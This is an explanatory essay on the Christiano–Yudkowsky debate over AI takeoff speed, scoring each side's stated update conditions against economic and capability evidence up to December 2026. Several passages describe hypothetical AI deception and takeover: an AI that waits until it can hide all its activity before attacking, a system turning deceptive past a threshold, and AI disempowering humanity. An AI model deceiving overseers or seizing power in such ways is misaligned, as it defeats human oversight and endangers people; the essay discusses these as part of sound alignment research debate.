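# What observations each side of the AI discontinuity debate says would change its mind

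## What do the two camps disagree about?

The AI discontinuity debate is about takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. The two camps are made up of researchers who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. The continuity camp, which includes Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Rohin Shah, expects AI ability and its effects to grow without large breaks, so that people can learn about strong systems by studying weaker ones. The discontinuity camp, which includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects a break after which earlier trends and alignment results stop holding. If the continuity camp is right, researchers can test their methods on systems too weak to do great harm and fix what fails, whereas if there is a break, the methods have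 to work the first time, on a system unlike any before it.

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 summary on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander traces the argument to a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected an AI revolution spread over decades, like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected one that took between a few hours and a few years. Christiano argued for the gradualist view in a 2018 essay, and the two sides debated at length in the autumn of 2021, on a chat server that MIRI set up for the purpose.

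Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky opened those conversations on 5 September 2021, with Soares as moderator. Yudkowsky explained in his first message that he thought alignment was extremely difficult, that some people seemed to disagree, and that a question this important should be settled. Ngo worked at OpenAI, Shah at DeepMind and Christiano at the Alignment Research Center, according to *AI views and disagreements AMA* (2022), which announced a public question session held afterward. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* also lists Cotra, of the funder Open Philanthropy, and Carl Shulman, of the Future of Humanity Institute. The chats ran until late November, and MIRI published them almost unedited. According to MIRI's index of the chats, the two sides disagreed about takeoff. Christiano thought that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was already essentially the technology for artificial general intelligence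 (AGI), and that more computing power would steadily increase its impact over the coming decades. Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and that once somebody did, the AGI would very quickly gain abilities that could save or destroy the world.

### Slow takeoff, and a world that ends on trend

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) gives the debate its one numerical test. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows a little under 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Under this test, a slow takeoff includes a period when growth is extraordinary by modern standards but still slow enough for people to observe and respond to before it accelerates further.

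Christiano's basic argument is that a worse version of a thing is easier to build than a good one, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as large an impact as the real one. He thinks this reasoning has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Still, Alexander reports that Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

The word "slow" has also caused confusion. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that Christiano's scenario is really a smooth takeoff, which may well take less calendar time because AI starts speeding up AI research earlier. The forecaster Tom Davidson's model is both smooth and fast. As Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes it, AI takes about three years to go from 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%, and significantly superhuman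 systems follow within another year.

Christiano's test measures how steeply AI's share of the economy rises, and that share can rise steeply without a break. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and assumes that AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of total output then comes when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the four years before that, AI output had grown from almost nothing to match human output. With a little help from ordinary growth, this had already doubled the economy once, so takeoff is slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, and human growth is left aside, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output. The economy has grown by just that eighth in the previous four years, so takeoff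 is fast by Christiano's definition, even though AI output follows a smooth exponential curve in both cases.

The threshold was also less extreme than Christiano thought. He had described it as set roughly to exceed any plausible historical precedent. But AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) had searched estimates of world output since prehistory for a doubling in some number of years with no earlier doubling in four times as many. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. When a commenter raised this, Christiano agreed that he had been wrong. He doubted the ancient figures and expected later revisions to soften them, but he granted that a fourfold acceleration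 would still not look very strange. He now compared his threshold to the agricultural revolution sped up some 10,000 times. These two uncertain Neolithic cases are weak evidence, but they mean that history does not rule out a fast takeoff by this definition.

Yudkowsky's own picture fits the test badly. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a log in which he works through the 2018 essay and then argues with its author, he says that growth "stays at 5%/year" and then everyone dies within seconds, so economists never record a period of spectacular growth. He adds that if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counts as the first one-year doubling, he is happy to argue that no four-year doubling will come before it.

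Yudkowsky believes that general intelligence has a core, a central mechanism that does little until it is complete and then does a great deal. His main evidence is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Natural selection shaped human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet people later used much the same brains to build nuclear plants. He concludes that a fairly small change in design opened up a huge range of abilities at once, and that AI research could stumble on such a change too. Christiano replies that evolution never selected for science or technology, so it missed easy gains, whereas AI developers optimise for usefulness and will find such gains as they go. Alexander found this convincing enough to put little weight on the chimpanzee comparison. It seems to me a fair reply to the claim that AI *must* jump, but a weaker one to the claim that it *could*,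 since nobody on either side has shown where the easy gains in machine intelligence lie.

### One word, three claims

People use "discontinuity" for three different claims. The ability claim is that AI will at some point improve much more in one step than past progress would suggest. The effects claim is that its impact on the world will increase suddenly. The alignment claim is that methods that kept weaker systems aligned will fail on stronger ones. A person can accept any one of these and reject the other two.

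The first claim is about ability. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, shocked specialists by how much it outdid its predecessor, and Yudkowsky counts it as a real jump. He also says that it had not much changed the world, because people could already design a vaccine in a day and approval took up the rest of the time. It didn't break anyone's alignment method either. Someone who expects many more jumps like this, each in a narrow field and held up by regulators, accepts only the claim about ability.

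Christiano gives an example in which AI's effects jump even though the systems improve steadily. He told Yudkowsky that a hard (abrupt) takeoff was very likely if people refused for some unrelated reason to use AI in AI research, or were unable to, and then one day became willing. Only the use of the systems would have changed overnight. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI waits while it can hide only 95% of what it is doing and attacks once it can hide everything, so a small gain in skill has an enormous effect.

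The alignment claim is best known from Soares, who named it the "sharp left turn" in 2022. He expects some team to train a system whose capabilities generalise far beyond its training, well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, but whose alignment does not. He compares this to evolution, which shaped our ancestors to leave descendants but produced humans who invented condoms once they could reason about reproduction. He argues that many kinds of training teach a system to think accurately, while nothing comparable pulls its aims towards human ones.

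Soares links a failure of alignment to a leap in ability, but the failure can happen without one. *takes on takeoff* describes a system whose way of categorising the world slowly diverges from the human one as it grows. Past some threshold, its behaviour abruptly becomes deceptive, although its internal structure has hardly changed. A researcher plotting its test scores might see nothing unusual.

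Steady progress therefore doesn't guarantee safety, and Christiano has never claimed that it does. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, from June 2022, he writes that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that there may be no "fire alarm" beforehand. People have nevertheless continued to confuse predicting steady progress with predicting safety. The philosopher Will MacAskill, a critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had to deny in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that he thought all would be well as long as the trend in capabilities held. Another critic, Clara Collier, conceded in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that she should have been more careful with terms including "fast takeoff", "intelligence explosion" and "radical discontinuity", but maintained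 that the book's story makes sense only with a radical break between the first AGI and the systems before it.

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher who wrote about "continuity assumptions" in 2022, thinks the assumptions are separable in principle but "strongly correlated" in practice. Someone who assumes a fundamental jump in one important variable tends to assume jumps in the others too, and ends up dividing AI systems into two groups. Systems before the jump cannot reason generally, deceive competently, kill you or help much with alignment, while systems after it can do all of these things. On the continuous view, there are also systems in between, such as one that tries to deceive but is bad at it. Researchers could catch that system with regular tests, slow down, and learn from it.

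Kulveit distinguishes a true discontinuity from very fast continuous progress. One reader objected that all AI progress comes in separate steps, as from GPT-2 to GPT-3, so the difference is only one of degree. That seems right, so the practical question for alignment is whether the steps are small enough for people to find a fault in one system before they build the next.

### What would count as evidence

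Kulveit doubts that single observations will do much to settle the debate. He compares a researcher's sense of continuity to a neural network trained on a lifetime of scientific reasoning, which one more data point barely changes. He also notes that clever people can usually reinterpret a result that doesn't fit their views. This is the reason for asking people to say in advance what would change their minds.

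An update condition is an observation that someone says in advance would change how strongly they believe something. A good one has a threshold, so that everyone can agree whether it has been met, and a date, so that a failed prediction can't be excused as merely late. It also states the size of the update, since dropping from 90% to 89% is a much smaller concession than dropping from 90% to 40%. Soares gives a condition with none of these. Asked in effect whether his view was unfalsifiable, he said that he might update on seeing AI pass certain "hopefully-I'll-know-it-when-I-see-it" levels of capability with no sharp left turn. He acknowledged that this was vague, and that full superintelligence without a left turn would convince him, but too late to be useful.

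How far an observation *should* move anyone depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is on one view than on the other. Suppose a damp patch appears on a ceiling, and the owner thinks a leaking pipe and a leaking roof equally likely. The patch then spreads during a week without rain. If the pipe is at fault, the chance of that is 80%; if the roof is, 10%. The likelihood ratio is 80 to 10, or 8. To get the new odds, multiply the old odds by the ratio:

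new odds = old odds × (probability if the pipe leaks ÷ probability if the roof leaks)

The dry week turns even odds into 8 to 1, so the owner should now be about 89% sure that the pipe is the source. With the same evidence, an owner who had started at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, would arrive at 2 to 1, about 67%. A ratio of 2 to 1 is one bit of evidence, and each doubling adds another, so the dry week provided three bits. If the patch also smells musty, and would do so 90% of the time with either leak, the ratio is 1 and the smell favors neither, however striking it may be.

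Much of the evidence people cite in the AI debate fits both views. Yudkowsky says that whatever form a fast takeoff takes, people will be able to find earlier systems that foreshadowed it, so finding such a precursor is only weak evidence against him. Ordinary economic growth doesn't distinguish the views well either, since he expects it to continue until the end and Christiano expects it to continue until AI becomes a large part of the economy. Alexander slightly overstates the similarity when he says that the two worlds look the same until you are dead, because a four-year doubling of world output would strongly favour Christiano while everyone was still alive to see it. But the similarity explains why the two men spent most of their first direct exchange looking for a near-term disagreement, and why they took months more to settle on a bet about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

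## Which economic events did each side say would count against it, and have they happened?

The near-term disagreements that Christiano and Yudkowsky found in September 2021 were mostly about money. This suited Christiano, who judged a technology's importance largely by what people will pay for it and offered to bet on almost any figure Yudkowsky chose. Yudkowsky offered few figures and said he didn't know a lot about the time before the end. Christiano also noticed that Yudkowsky couldn't win a bet against rapid growth until doom. Most of the conditions, almost none of which have dates, are therefore events that would count against Yudkowsky if they happened, and against Christiano only if takeoff came without them.

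### Trillions of dollars

Christiano expects large leaps to be rare in a field where many well-funded groups already compete, because they will have taken the easy gains. He thinks AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, pulled ahead because a large laboratory had entered a contest that individual programmers used to lead. The argument covers AGI only if AI becomes this competitive before takeoff. On 14 September he estimated current spending at roughly $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and guessed that it would rise to trillions, with AI revenues probably in the trillions too.

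Yudkowsky and Christiano came closest to a clear disagreement here, since Yudkowsky replied that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He said nothing stronger against any other economic event, but he still allowed for an exception. He could imagine a chatbot persuading hundreds of millions of people to hand over much of their income before regulators could stop it, and investors then putting in trillions to build more such chatbots, though he didn't expect this to happen.

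A week later Yudkowsky gave a much better condition, with spending thresholds and an estimate of how strongly the evidence would favour Christiano. By then the two of them and Cotra were guessing at the cost of the whole effort to build AGI. Yudkowsky said an outside observer should weakly start to suspect that Christiano was right once spending on a particular AGI project passed $50 billion. Spending of $10 trillion would be perhaps 20 times as probable on Christiano's view as on his own. Yudkowsky had first offered the $10 trillion figure as a guess at what Christiano would say, choosing an amount that would shock Yudkowsky himself. Christiano then agreed that it was in the right range for everything together, including research, chip manufacturing and data centres.

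Much of this money has since arrived. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, took in $115.8 billion in the three months to late October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. Data centres accounted for about 93% of it, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At that rate, customers spend about $430 billion a year on one company's data-centre products, not counting buildings, electricity, staff or rival chips. Nvidia expects $130 billion in the next quarter, which is a week longer than usual, and its supply commitments have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

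Annual investment is therefore well into the hundreds of billions, and one or two more doublings would take it into the trillions. Revenue is further from that level. Most of Nvidia's revenue is other companies' investment, made in the hope of future sales, and AI users do not yet pay anywhere near trillions a year.

Planned spending, at least, has passed Yudkowsky's lower threshold. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. Yudkowsky gave no ratio for sums between $50 billion and $10 trillion. If $50 billion favours neither side and the evidence grows evenly with each doubling from there, then $100 billion on one project favours Christiano by about 1.5 to 1, and $500 billion by a little under 4 to 1. Someone who began at even odds would then put the probability that Christiano is right between 60% and 79%.

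The lower end is probably nearer the truth, because people who shared Yudkowsky's outlook also expected a boom. Yudkowsky said he believed Soares had bought shares in AI companies. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote at the time that his position was close to Yudkowsky's, published a scenario in which AI revenue in 2023 was high enough to recoup training costs of more than $100 million. Both the costs and the revenue reached those levels, according to Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, with OpenAI's annualised revenue above $2 billion by the end of 2023. The continuity camp did forecast the spending carefully, though. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's judgement that Cotra and Davidson came close on how much companies would be willing to spend, and more or less predicted the data-centre boom.

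Christiano also named two events that would count against his own view. One was a jump from having spent $100 billion on research "ever" to spending $1 trillion in a single year, which he said would bring his view closer to Yudkowsky's. A rise that sudden would leave competitors no time to enter the field. Nothing like it has happened. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew by 110% over the past year, and a single quarter's sales now exceed $100 billion. If chip purchases count as research spending, the jump can no longer happen as he described it, because total spending has already passed $100 billion.

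The other event was low growth of AI overall. Christiano said this would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view, even though Yudkowsky didn't predict it, because Christiano was forecasting a rise to "absurd levels quite fast". Fast growth must therefore count against Yudkowsky's view, but perhaps not by much. If, to use made-up numbers, Christiano had given fast growth a 90% chance and Yudkowsky 50%, low growth would have favoured Yudkowsky by 50 to 10, or 5 to 1. Fast growth would favour Christiano by only 90 to 50, or 1.8 to 1.

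### The price of one model

In early 2022, Yudkowsky commented on Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), a post about their wager on mathematics. He listed three events that he thought were more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was: average programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling in any four-year period before the end, and $10 trillion spent on training any AI model.

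Christiano was happy to bet on the doubling but said the other two weren't his predictions. He didn't expect many programmers ever to be paid $10 million, and he thought nobody would spend $10 trillion on one model until after humanity had faced the danger from misaligned AI. In September the $10 trillion figure had meant the cost of the whole effort, but now it meant the cost of a single system, and neither man expected to see that in time to learn from it. Nobody has spent that much on one model. At the current rate, Nvidia's data-centre sales would take more than 20 years to add up to $10 trillion.

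Christiano suggested a softer version, training runs costing $1 billion, and assumed he thought these much more likely than Yudkowsky did. He added that such a run wouldn't refute anyone, because evidence mostly weakens a worldview gradually. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2024 that some models then in training cost about that much. This counts slightly in Christiano's favor, but exactly how much is unknown because Yudkowsky had never given his own probability.

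### Nvidia's markup

When Yudkowsky mentioned Google's own AI chips, Christiano replied that they were about as good as Nvidia's, and that Nvidia charged ten times its costs only because its lead was so large. Yudkowsky asked how a company could sustain such a markup, which seemed to him a "pretty un-Paul-ish state of affairs", since competitors in a crowded field should have undercut it.

Christiano answered that the lead had never been worth much, because Nvidia hadn't sold many chips outside gaming, and that it wouldn't last. He predicted an eventual move away from Nvidia's type of chip, cheaper computing as Nvidia's markup shrank, and a fall in Nvidia's shares relative to other companies exposed to AI. He admitted that he had made the same bet over the previous year and lost, because his semiconductor shares rose 50% while Nvidia rose 70%, but the loss only made him like the bet more.

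Five years later the markup is still there. According to Xinhua, Nvidia's gross margin, the share of sales left after the direct cost of making the goods, was 74.8% in the latest quarter, which means its products sold for about four times what they cost to make. In the financial year that included the conversation, the margin was about 65%, or a little under three times cost. These figures cover the whole company, so they don't test Christiano's tenfold estimate for its AI chips, but the rise is unfavorable to his position. Nvidia expects the margin to fall to 71% to 72% next quarter, according to secwatch.observer, which would still be about three and a half times cost.

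Christiano said "eventual", so his prediction can't strictly have failed yet, and Yudkowsky never got a date when he asked what period it covered. But anyone who acted on it in 2021 has waited five years for competition to do what Christiano expected, during the largest expansion the industry has known. Yudkowsky gains little from this directly, because he declined to make his own prediction, and Christiano had told him that without one he couldn't later claim that reality had proved him right.

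The failed prediction matters more for the argument about crowded fields. Yudkowsky said the next day that TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia and others, had an advantage nobody shared, as Intel had before it, even though competitors were investing billions. Nvidia is now a third example. Keeping a lead for years isn't a sudden leap, so it doesn't contradict Christiano's main claim, which is about leaps. But he had used the same economic reasoning to predict that a lead like this would erode, and so far it hasn't.

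### Coding tools and translation

OpenAI had released Codex, a model that writes computer code, that summer. Christiano thought it was an impressive demonstration but not yet useful. He predicted that its value would be modest compared with the cost of the research, and that its revenue would quickly reach a level below $10 million a year and then double annually.

A market that earned $10 million in 2021 and doubled every year would earn $160 million in 2025 and $320 million in 2026. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that its coding agent, Claude Code, had reached annualised revenue of $1 billion six months after its general release. Growth from $10 million to $1 billion in four years means more than tripling every year, even without counting competing products, so Christiano's growth rate was far too low.

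Christiano's miss is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky, who had spread his belief over many outcomes that didn't occur either. Yudkowsky had said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He did half-offer a bet in which Christiano took his own forecast and Yudkowsky took "literally anything else but that", and he would have won it. Christiano reasonably turned it down because he was no more surprised than Yudkowsky when a product failed to make money, though a big jump in value would have surprised him.

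The two men then sketched a fairer test, in which Christiano would win if coding income rose as a smooth exponential and Yudkowsky if it looked "jumpier". Revenue that triples every year is as smooth as revenue that doubles, so the speed of growth doesn't decide the test. The result depends heavily on whose revenue is counted. Claude Code alone went from nothing to $1 billion in half a year, which looks like a jump, but it entered a market that earlier assistants had been building for several years. Christiano had also said that the size of the steps would depend on arbitrary decisions about when to release.

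Yudkowsky said that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would choose a relatively unregulated business such as Codex or romantic chatbots. He deserves some credit for naming the industry, though he attached no number to the prediction. He also worried that competition would hold sellers' earnings well below the value of what they sold, while Christiano worried that slow adoption by programmers would make revenue grow smoothly even if the technology improved suddenly. Both possibilities make revenue an imperfect guide to what the systems can do. In December 2024, for example, a writer on the blog Planned Obsolescence registered forecasts for the end of 2025 that turned out to be somewhat too optimistic about AI's benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about its revenue.

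Christiano's prediction about machine translation is harder to score. In the comments on the published chat, he guessed that the market was worth about $100 million a year and would grow by closer to 2x a year than 10x. Specifically, he claimed that most of the total growth, on a logarithmic scale, would come in years when the market less than tripled. Five years of doubling would bring it to $3.2 billion, while five years of tenfold growth would bring it to $10 trillion, which has plainly not happened. But a single year of tenfold growth among slower ones could still have made his claim false.

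Yudkowsky said his model permitted large jumps in how many people used machine translation, but was much less clear on whether anyone could charge a lot for it. General chatbots now include translation among many other services, and free tools also translate, so there is no separate translation income that would settle the question. In a related forecast, Christiano said he would be pretty surprised if romantic chatbots earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion, while Yudkowsky leaned towards the chatbots getting there first. This is also hard to settle, because people can now have romantic conversations with a general assistant, and it is far from obvious how much of the subscription to count.

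### Growth in the world economy

Near the end of the first night, Christiano proposed 10% growth in world output in a single year, before doom, as another sign. He thought this very likely, though perhaps too late to help anyone. Yudkowsky said it seemed hard to achieve, unless somebody used GPT-4 to fake enthusiasm on Twitter for building more houses. He wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic year. But if the growth clearly came from AI having spread that widely, he would accept it as the beginning of what he called "Paul's Prophecy", partly because it would show that AGI had taken so long to arrive, though such growth was also possible under his own model.

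He later added a complication. If making computing hardware were 2.5% of world output and quadrupled, that alone would add 7.5 percentage points of growth, most of the 10%. Yudkowsky said such growth would start to look like part of his own scenario, in which AI improves itself in a runaway process. So 10% growth would favour Christiano if it were spread across many industries, but would be much more ambiguous if it came almost entirely from chip factories.

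Neither kind of event has happened. World output still grows at around 3% a year, far too slowly to double in four years. Nvidia's revenue, at its latest quarterly rate, is less than half of one percent of world output, so even another doubling would barely show in world output. Christiano expected AI hardware, software and the research behind them to make up roughly 10% to 20% of output by the time AI took over its own improvement. If he is right, the test hasn't properly begun.

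In 2022, Christiano offered terms for a bet on the four-year doubling, with a deadline of 2045. Yudkowsky could win early if, for instance, the economy grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before, since that would leave no time for four years of slower growth. Christiano admitted that paying out only just before the end, on somewhat arbitrary conditions, was unsatisfying.

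Yudkowsky also said that if Tesla were preparing to build a factory that could make a complete copy of itself, including the mining, the chips and the solar panels, "we're clearly in the Paulverse", meaning the world Christiano expects. Christiano expected factories to automate the building of factories before the end, but only once the economy's four-year doubling was under way. A factory that could copy itself within two years while the economy grew at its usual pace would therefore count against Christiano. No company has built such a factory.

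### Why Yudkowsky thinks GDP hides the real dispute

Yudkowsky expects little economic growth before the end because he thinks governments and institutions will block it. He argues that they already block improvements that take only a little cleverness, so the only profitable ones are clever enough to get round the rules. A version of e-gold, an early digital currency, that was 10% better would have been just as illegal, so somebody had to invent Bitcoin. He blames regulation for most of the cost of aircraft and medical technology, and points out that people aren't allowed to build houses in many places, so AI won't be allowed to either. Flawless translation would not change immigration law. Self-driving cars that handle 99% of situations could be very valuable in a new city with no other traffic, but he expects nobody to build one. Yudkowsky could picture a neighbouring version of reality,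 with open borders and free construction, whose output doubles before AGI hits it hard, but he wrote that "This world is not Earth".

Christiano thought Yudkowsky had picked the wrong industries. He expected housing and healthcare to change slowly under any scenario, and early growth to come from factories, robots, solar panels, mining equipment, power lines and chips. Some governments might block that growth, he thought, but probably not all of them would. Cotra added that huge gains could come from research, manufacturing and shipping, where there are fewer rules and no customers to reassure. Yudkowsky partly agreed, granting that AI would matter much more than he usually assumed if it entered every stage of chip production and nothing else held it back.

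AI investment has mostly gone into chips, data centres and software, as Christiano and Cotra said it could, and regulators haven't stopped it. That counts against the broadest version of Yudkowsky's argument, in which almost no AI short of revolutionary AI gets into the economy. A narrower version still fits the evidence, because he had named coding as an exception and because a boom that leaves world growth at 3% is as consistent with his view as with Christiano's.

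Regulation is only part of Yudkowsky's objection to GDP. He argues that world output combines many activities, each with its own bottlenecks, so it stays smooth whatever any one technology is doing. An inventor with 95% of the knowledge needed to make a self-replicating organism doesn't have 95% of its effect on the world, or even 10%. Yudkowsky wants to argue about whether general intelligence has a core, and whether somebody could reach it from a part of the field that has attracted little money. The Wright brothers spent very little compared with everyone else who was trying to improve travel. The world might likewise put a trillion dollars into AI research, as Christiano predicts, and then be destroyed by an odd prototype from outside the main effort. Yudkowsky suspected that the talk of GDP was probably concealing an important crux, because caring about GDP felt "pretty alien" to him.

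If a group could come out of nowhere with a system that ended the world, Christiano would expect other groups to come out of nowhere with products worth $100 billion a year. He would find it crazy for somebody to spend $1 billion on research and then earn $100 billion a year from it. No AI company has done that; the ones with large revenues spent many billions first. But Yudkowsky can reply that regulation keeps such products off the market, in which case their absence is very little evidence about whether the dangerous system is possible.

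Christiano said he could accept a disagreement with no visible consequences before the end if Yudkowsky stopped claiming that his worldview had made great predictions. That seems fair, because the argument about regulation explains why a break might come without warning in the economic figures but gives no reason to expect one, so Yudkowsky's case for a break has to rest on what the systems can do.

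### The economic conditions in December 2026

| Condition | Who loses if it occurs | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment and revenue reach trillions a year before takeoff | Yudkowsky | Partly: buyers spend about $430 billion a year on Nvidia's data-centre products alone, but AI revenue is far below trillions |
| One AGI project costs more than $50 billion | Yudkowsky, slightly | Yes, counting announced plans |
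| Research spending jumps from $100 billion ever to $1 trillion in one year | Christiano | No |
| AI grows little overall | Christiano | No |
| Nvidia keeps its markup | Christiano | Yes so far: gross margin of 74.8% |
| Coding revenue grows much faster than doubling each year | Christiano, with little gain for Yudkowsky | Yes |
| Machine translation grows nearer 10x than 2x a year | Christiano | Not tenfold every year; otherwise unresolved |
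| A training run costs $1 billion | Yudkowsky, slightly | Yes, going by Amodei's 2024 statement |
| World output grows 10% in a year, clearly because of AI | Yudkowsky | No: growth is around 3% |
| World output doubles within four years | Yudkowsky | No |
| Training one model costs $10 trillion | Yudkowsky, though Christiano doesn't expect it before takeoff either | No |
| A company prepares a factory that can fully copy itself | Yudkowsky; Christiano if it works before growth speeds up | No such factory exists |

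## Which jumps in AI ability did each side say would count, and have they occurred?

Christiano and Yudkowsky found bets on AI benchmarks no easier to arrange than bets on money. Christiano expected to win by extending trends, but Yudkowsky said he would extend them too, at least where two years of data existed. Yudkowsky expected some trends to break upwards but couldn't say which, just as he couldn't have singled out Go in 2015, so he thought a fair bet would have to cover a portfolio of trends. They never agreed on one. But each described a few developments in the technology itself that his view required or ruled out, and several of these can now be checked against five years of progress.

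### Years in the human range

Christiano expected AI to move slowly through the human range on many tasks, meaning the span from a weak human performer to the best one. He thought Yudkowsky's view implied that AI would go quickly from much worse than humans to much better. He suggested measuring how long AI took to get from the level of the 10,000th-best chess player to that of the tenth-best, from the work of a $50,000-a-year engineer to that of a $500,000-a-year one, or from an average high-school student to a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Chess and Go programs had needed decades to go from strong amateur to the best in the world, and Christiano thought other tasks would take years.

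Yudkowsky's closest prediction was that these transitions from subhuman to superhuman ability would keep getting shorter, as Go's had been shorter than chess's. He expected AI to replace most highly paid programmers soon after it could replace most low-paid ones. But his forecast overlaps with Christiano's. Cotra recalled Yudkowsky saying that the gap between subhuman and superhuman AI could be two hours if AI was already rapidly improving itself, or a couple of years if progress looked more like AlphaGo's. She pointed out that Christiano basically believed it would take a couple of years. A transition lasting weeks would therefore count against Christiano and one lasting decades would count against Yudkowsky, but one lasting about two years would hardly distinguish their views.

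Programming is the best-documented case. Christiano predicted "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would greatly speed up programmers before the end. In 2021 he didn't yet count Codex as useful. Five years later, researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, compared public models with skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models usually matched or beat the people. This fits the transition Christiano described, which would take about five years and produce useful products along the way. He deserves some credit because his forecast was narrower than Yudkowsky's.

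### AlphaGo and the crowded field

Christiano committed himself more firmly on where breakthroughs would come from. He said a big application of AI would seriously challenge his view if it came from a clever insight in a field that wasn't already crowded with well-funded groups. He predicted that whatever leads to transformative AI will have more work behind it than language models had in 2021, when he judged that field to be 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than semiconductors. He said a clear exception close to transformative AI would falsify his worldview, and that a single exception would be a serious problem even some way short of it.

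Yudkowsky thought that history was full of exceptions. By his account, small software teams regularly beat large corporations until about 2000. He also cited the atomic bomb, a strange prototype within the much larger weapons industry. Christiano regarded the bomb as the outer limit of what was plausible. It took years and tens of billions of dollars to develop, and it came from a country with about 35% of the world's munitions spending.

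They argued longest over AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. Yudkowsky thought it had broken the trend in Go and surprised gradualists. Christiano tried to measure how far ahead of the trend it was. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by who beats whom. DeepMind's later version was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is 16 years of ordinary progress in roughly five. Christiano first guessed that DeepMind was five or six years ahead of the trend, then raised his estimate to about ten after allowing for extra hardware and for ratings inflated by self-play.

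That is a large jump, and Christiano conceded that it was bigger than he had first said. He still held that reaching the level of the best humans had not been much of a discontinuity, since much of the lead came afterwards. Christiano had begun by measuring in stones, the handicap unit used in Go. Yudkowsky distrusted this kind of analysis because he worried that someone looking back can always find a scale on which a surprise looks smooth.

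Yudkowsky misremembered how unexpected AlphaGo's win against Lee was. He recalled that superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance, and that he had gone along with them. Commenters on the published chat looked up the figures and found that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open had given AlphaGo a 65% chance the day before the first game, and that its forecast had been fairly stable since early February. Metaculus, a similar site, had given it 64%. One commenter concluded that people should trust superforecasters slightly more and Yudkowsky slightly less.

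AlphaGo may still have surprised people despite the correction. Other commenters dated the surprise to January 2016, when DeepMind revealed that the program had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui. Two years earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had written in *Superintelligence* that Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade. Yudkowsky had also told Christiano that the Fan Hui result was the greater shock. Christiano said that an earlier paper on neural networks for Go had made AlphaGo easy to predict. When Yudkowsky asked if he had said so at the time, Christiano could only offer to search his old comments.

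AlphaGo was a real jump in ability that many informed people failed to predict. It doesn't test the crowded-field condition, though, because computer Go wasn't a crowded field when DeepMind arrived. The record since 2021 fits Christiano's view better. The most widely used AI products, chatbots and coding agents, came from language models, the best-funded part of the field. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the best models, and no small group has overtaken them with an idea from another part of the field. This is only modest evidence for Christiano's view, because by November 2021 Yudkowsky also thought a cheap upset was possible but not the most likely outcome. He noted that most of the interesting results were coming from people who spent heavily on computing.

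### A core that works only when complete

Yudkowsky expects a break mainly because he thinks general intelligence has a core, which he calls the core of generality. He contrasted his picture of how the world starts to end with Christiano's. In Christiano's, somebody turns up a dial by 50% and things happen 50% faster every year, while in Yudkowsky's, somebody adds a missing gear and a stationary machine begins to move.

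He also argued that a general intelligence can look like a poor investment until very late. Humans could not outrun cheetahs until they had accumulated the enormous amount of intelligence needed to build vehicles. An investor in fast animals who compared them by speed would have kept funding better muscles and tendons, and would never have thought of copying humans. AI developers might likewise fund narrow systems that earn more, while general systems improve almost unnoticed.

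Christiano replied that the analogy leaves out the most valuable use of a general system. An AI that would make a poor factory robot could still be worth a lot of money by helping to design robots or better AI. He thought a mediocre version would be spectacularly valuable for research years before a great one existed. The cheetah analogy has no equivalent, since half-intelligent apes could not help natural selection produce better designs.

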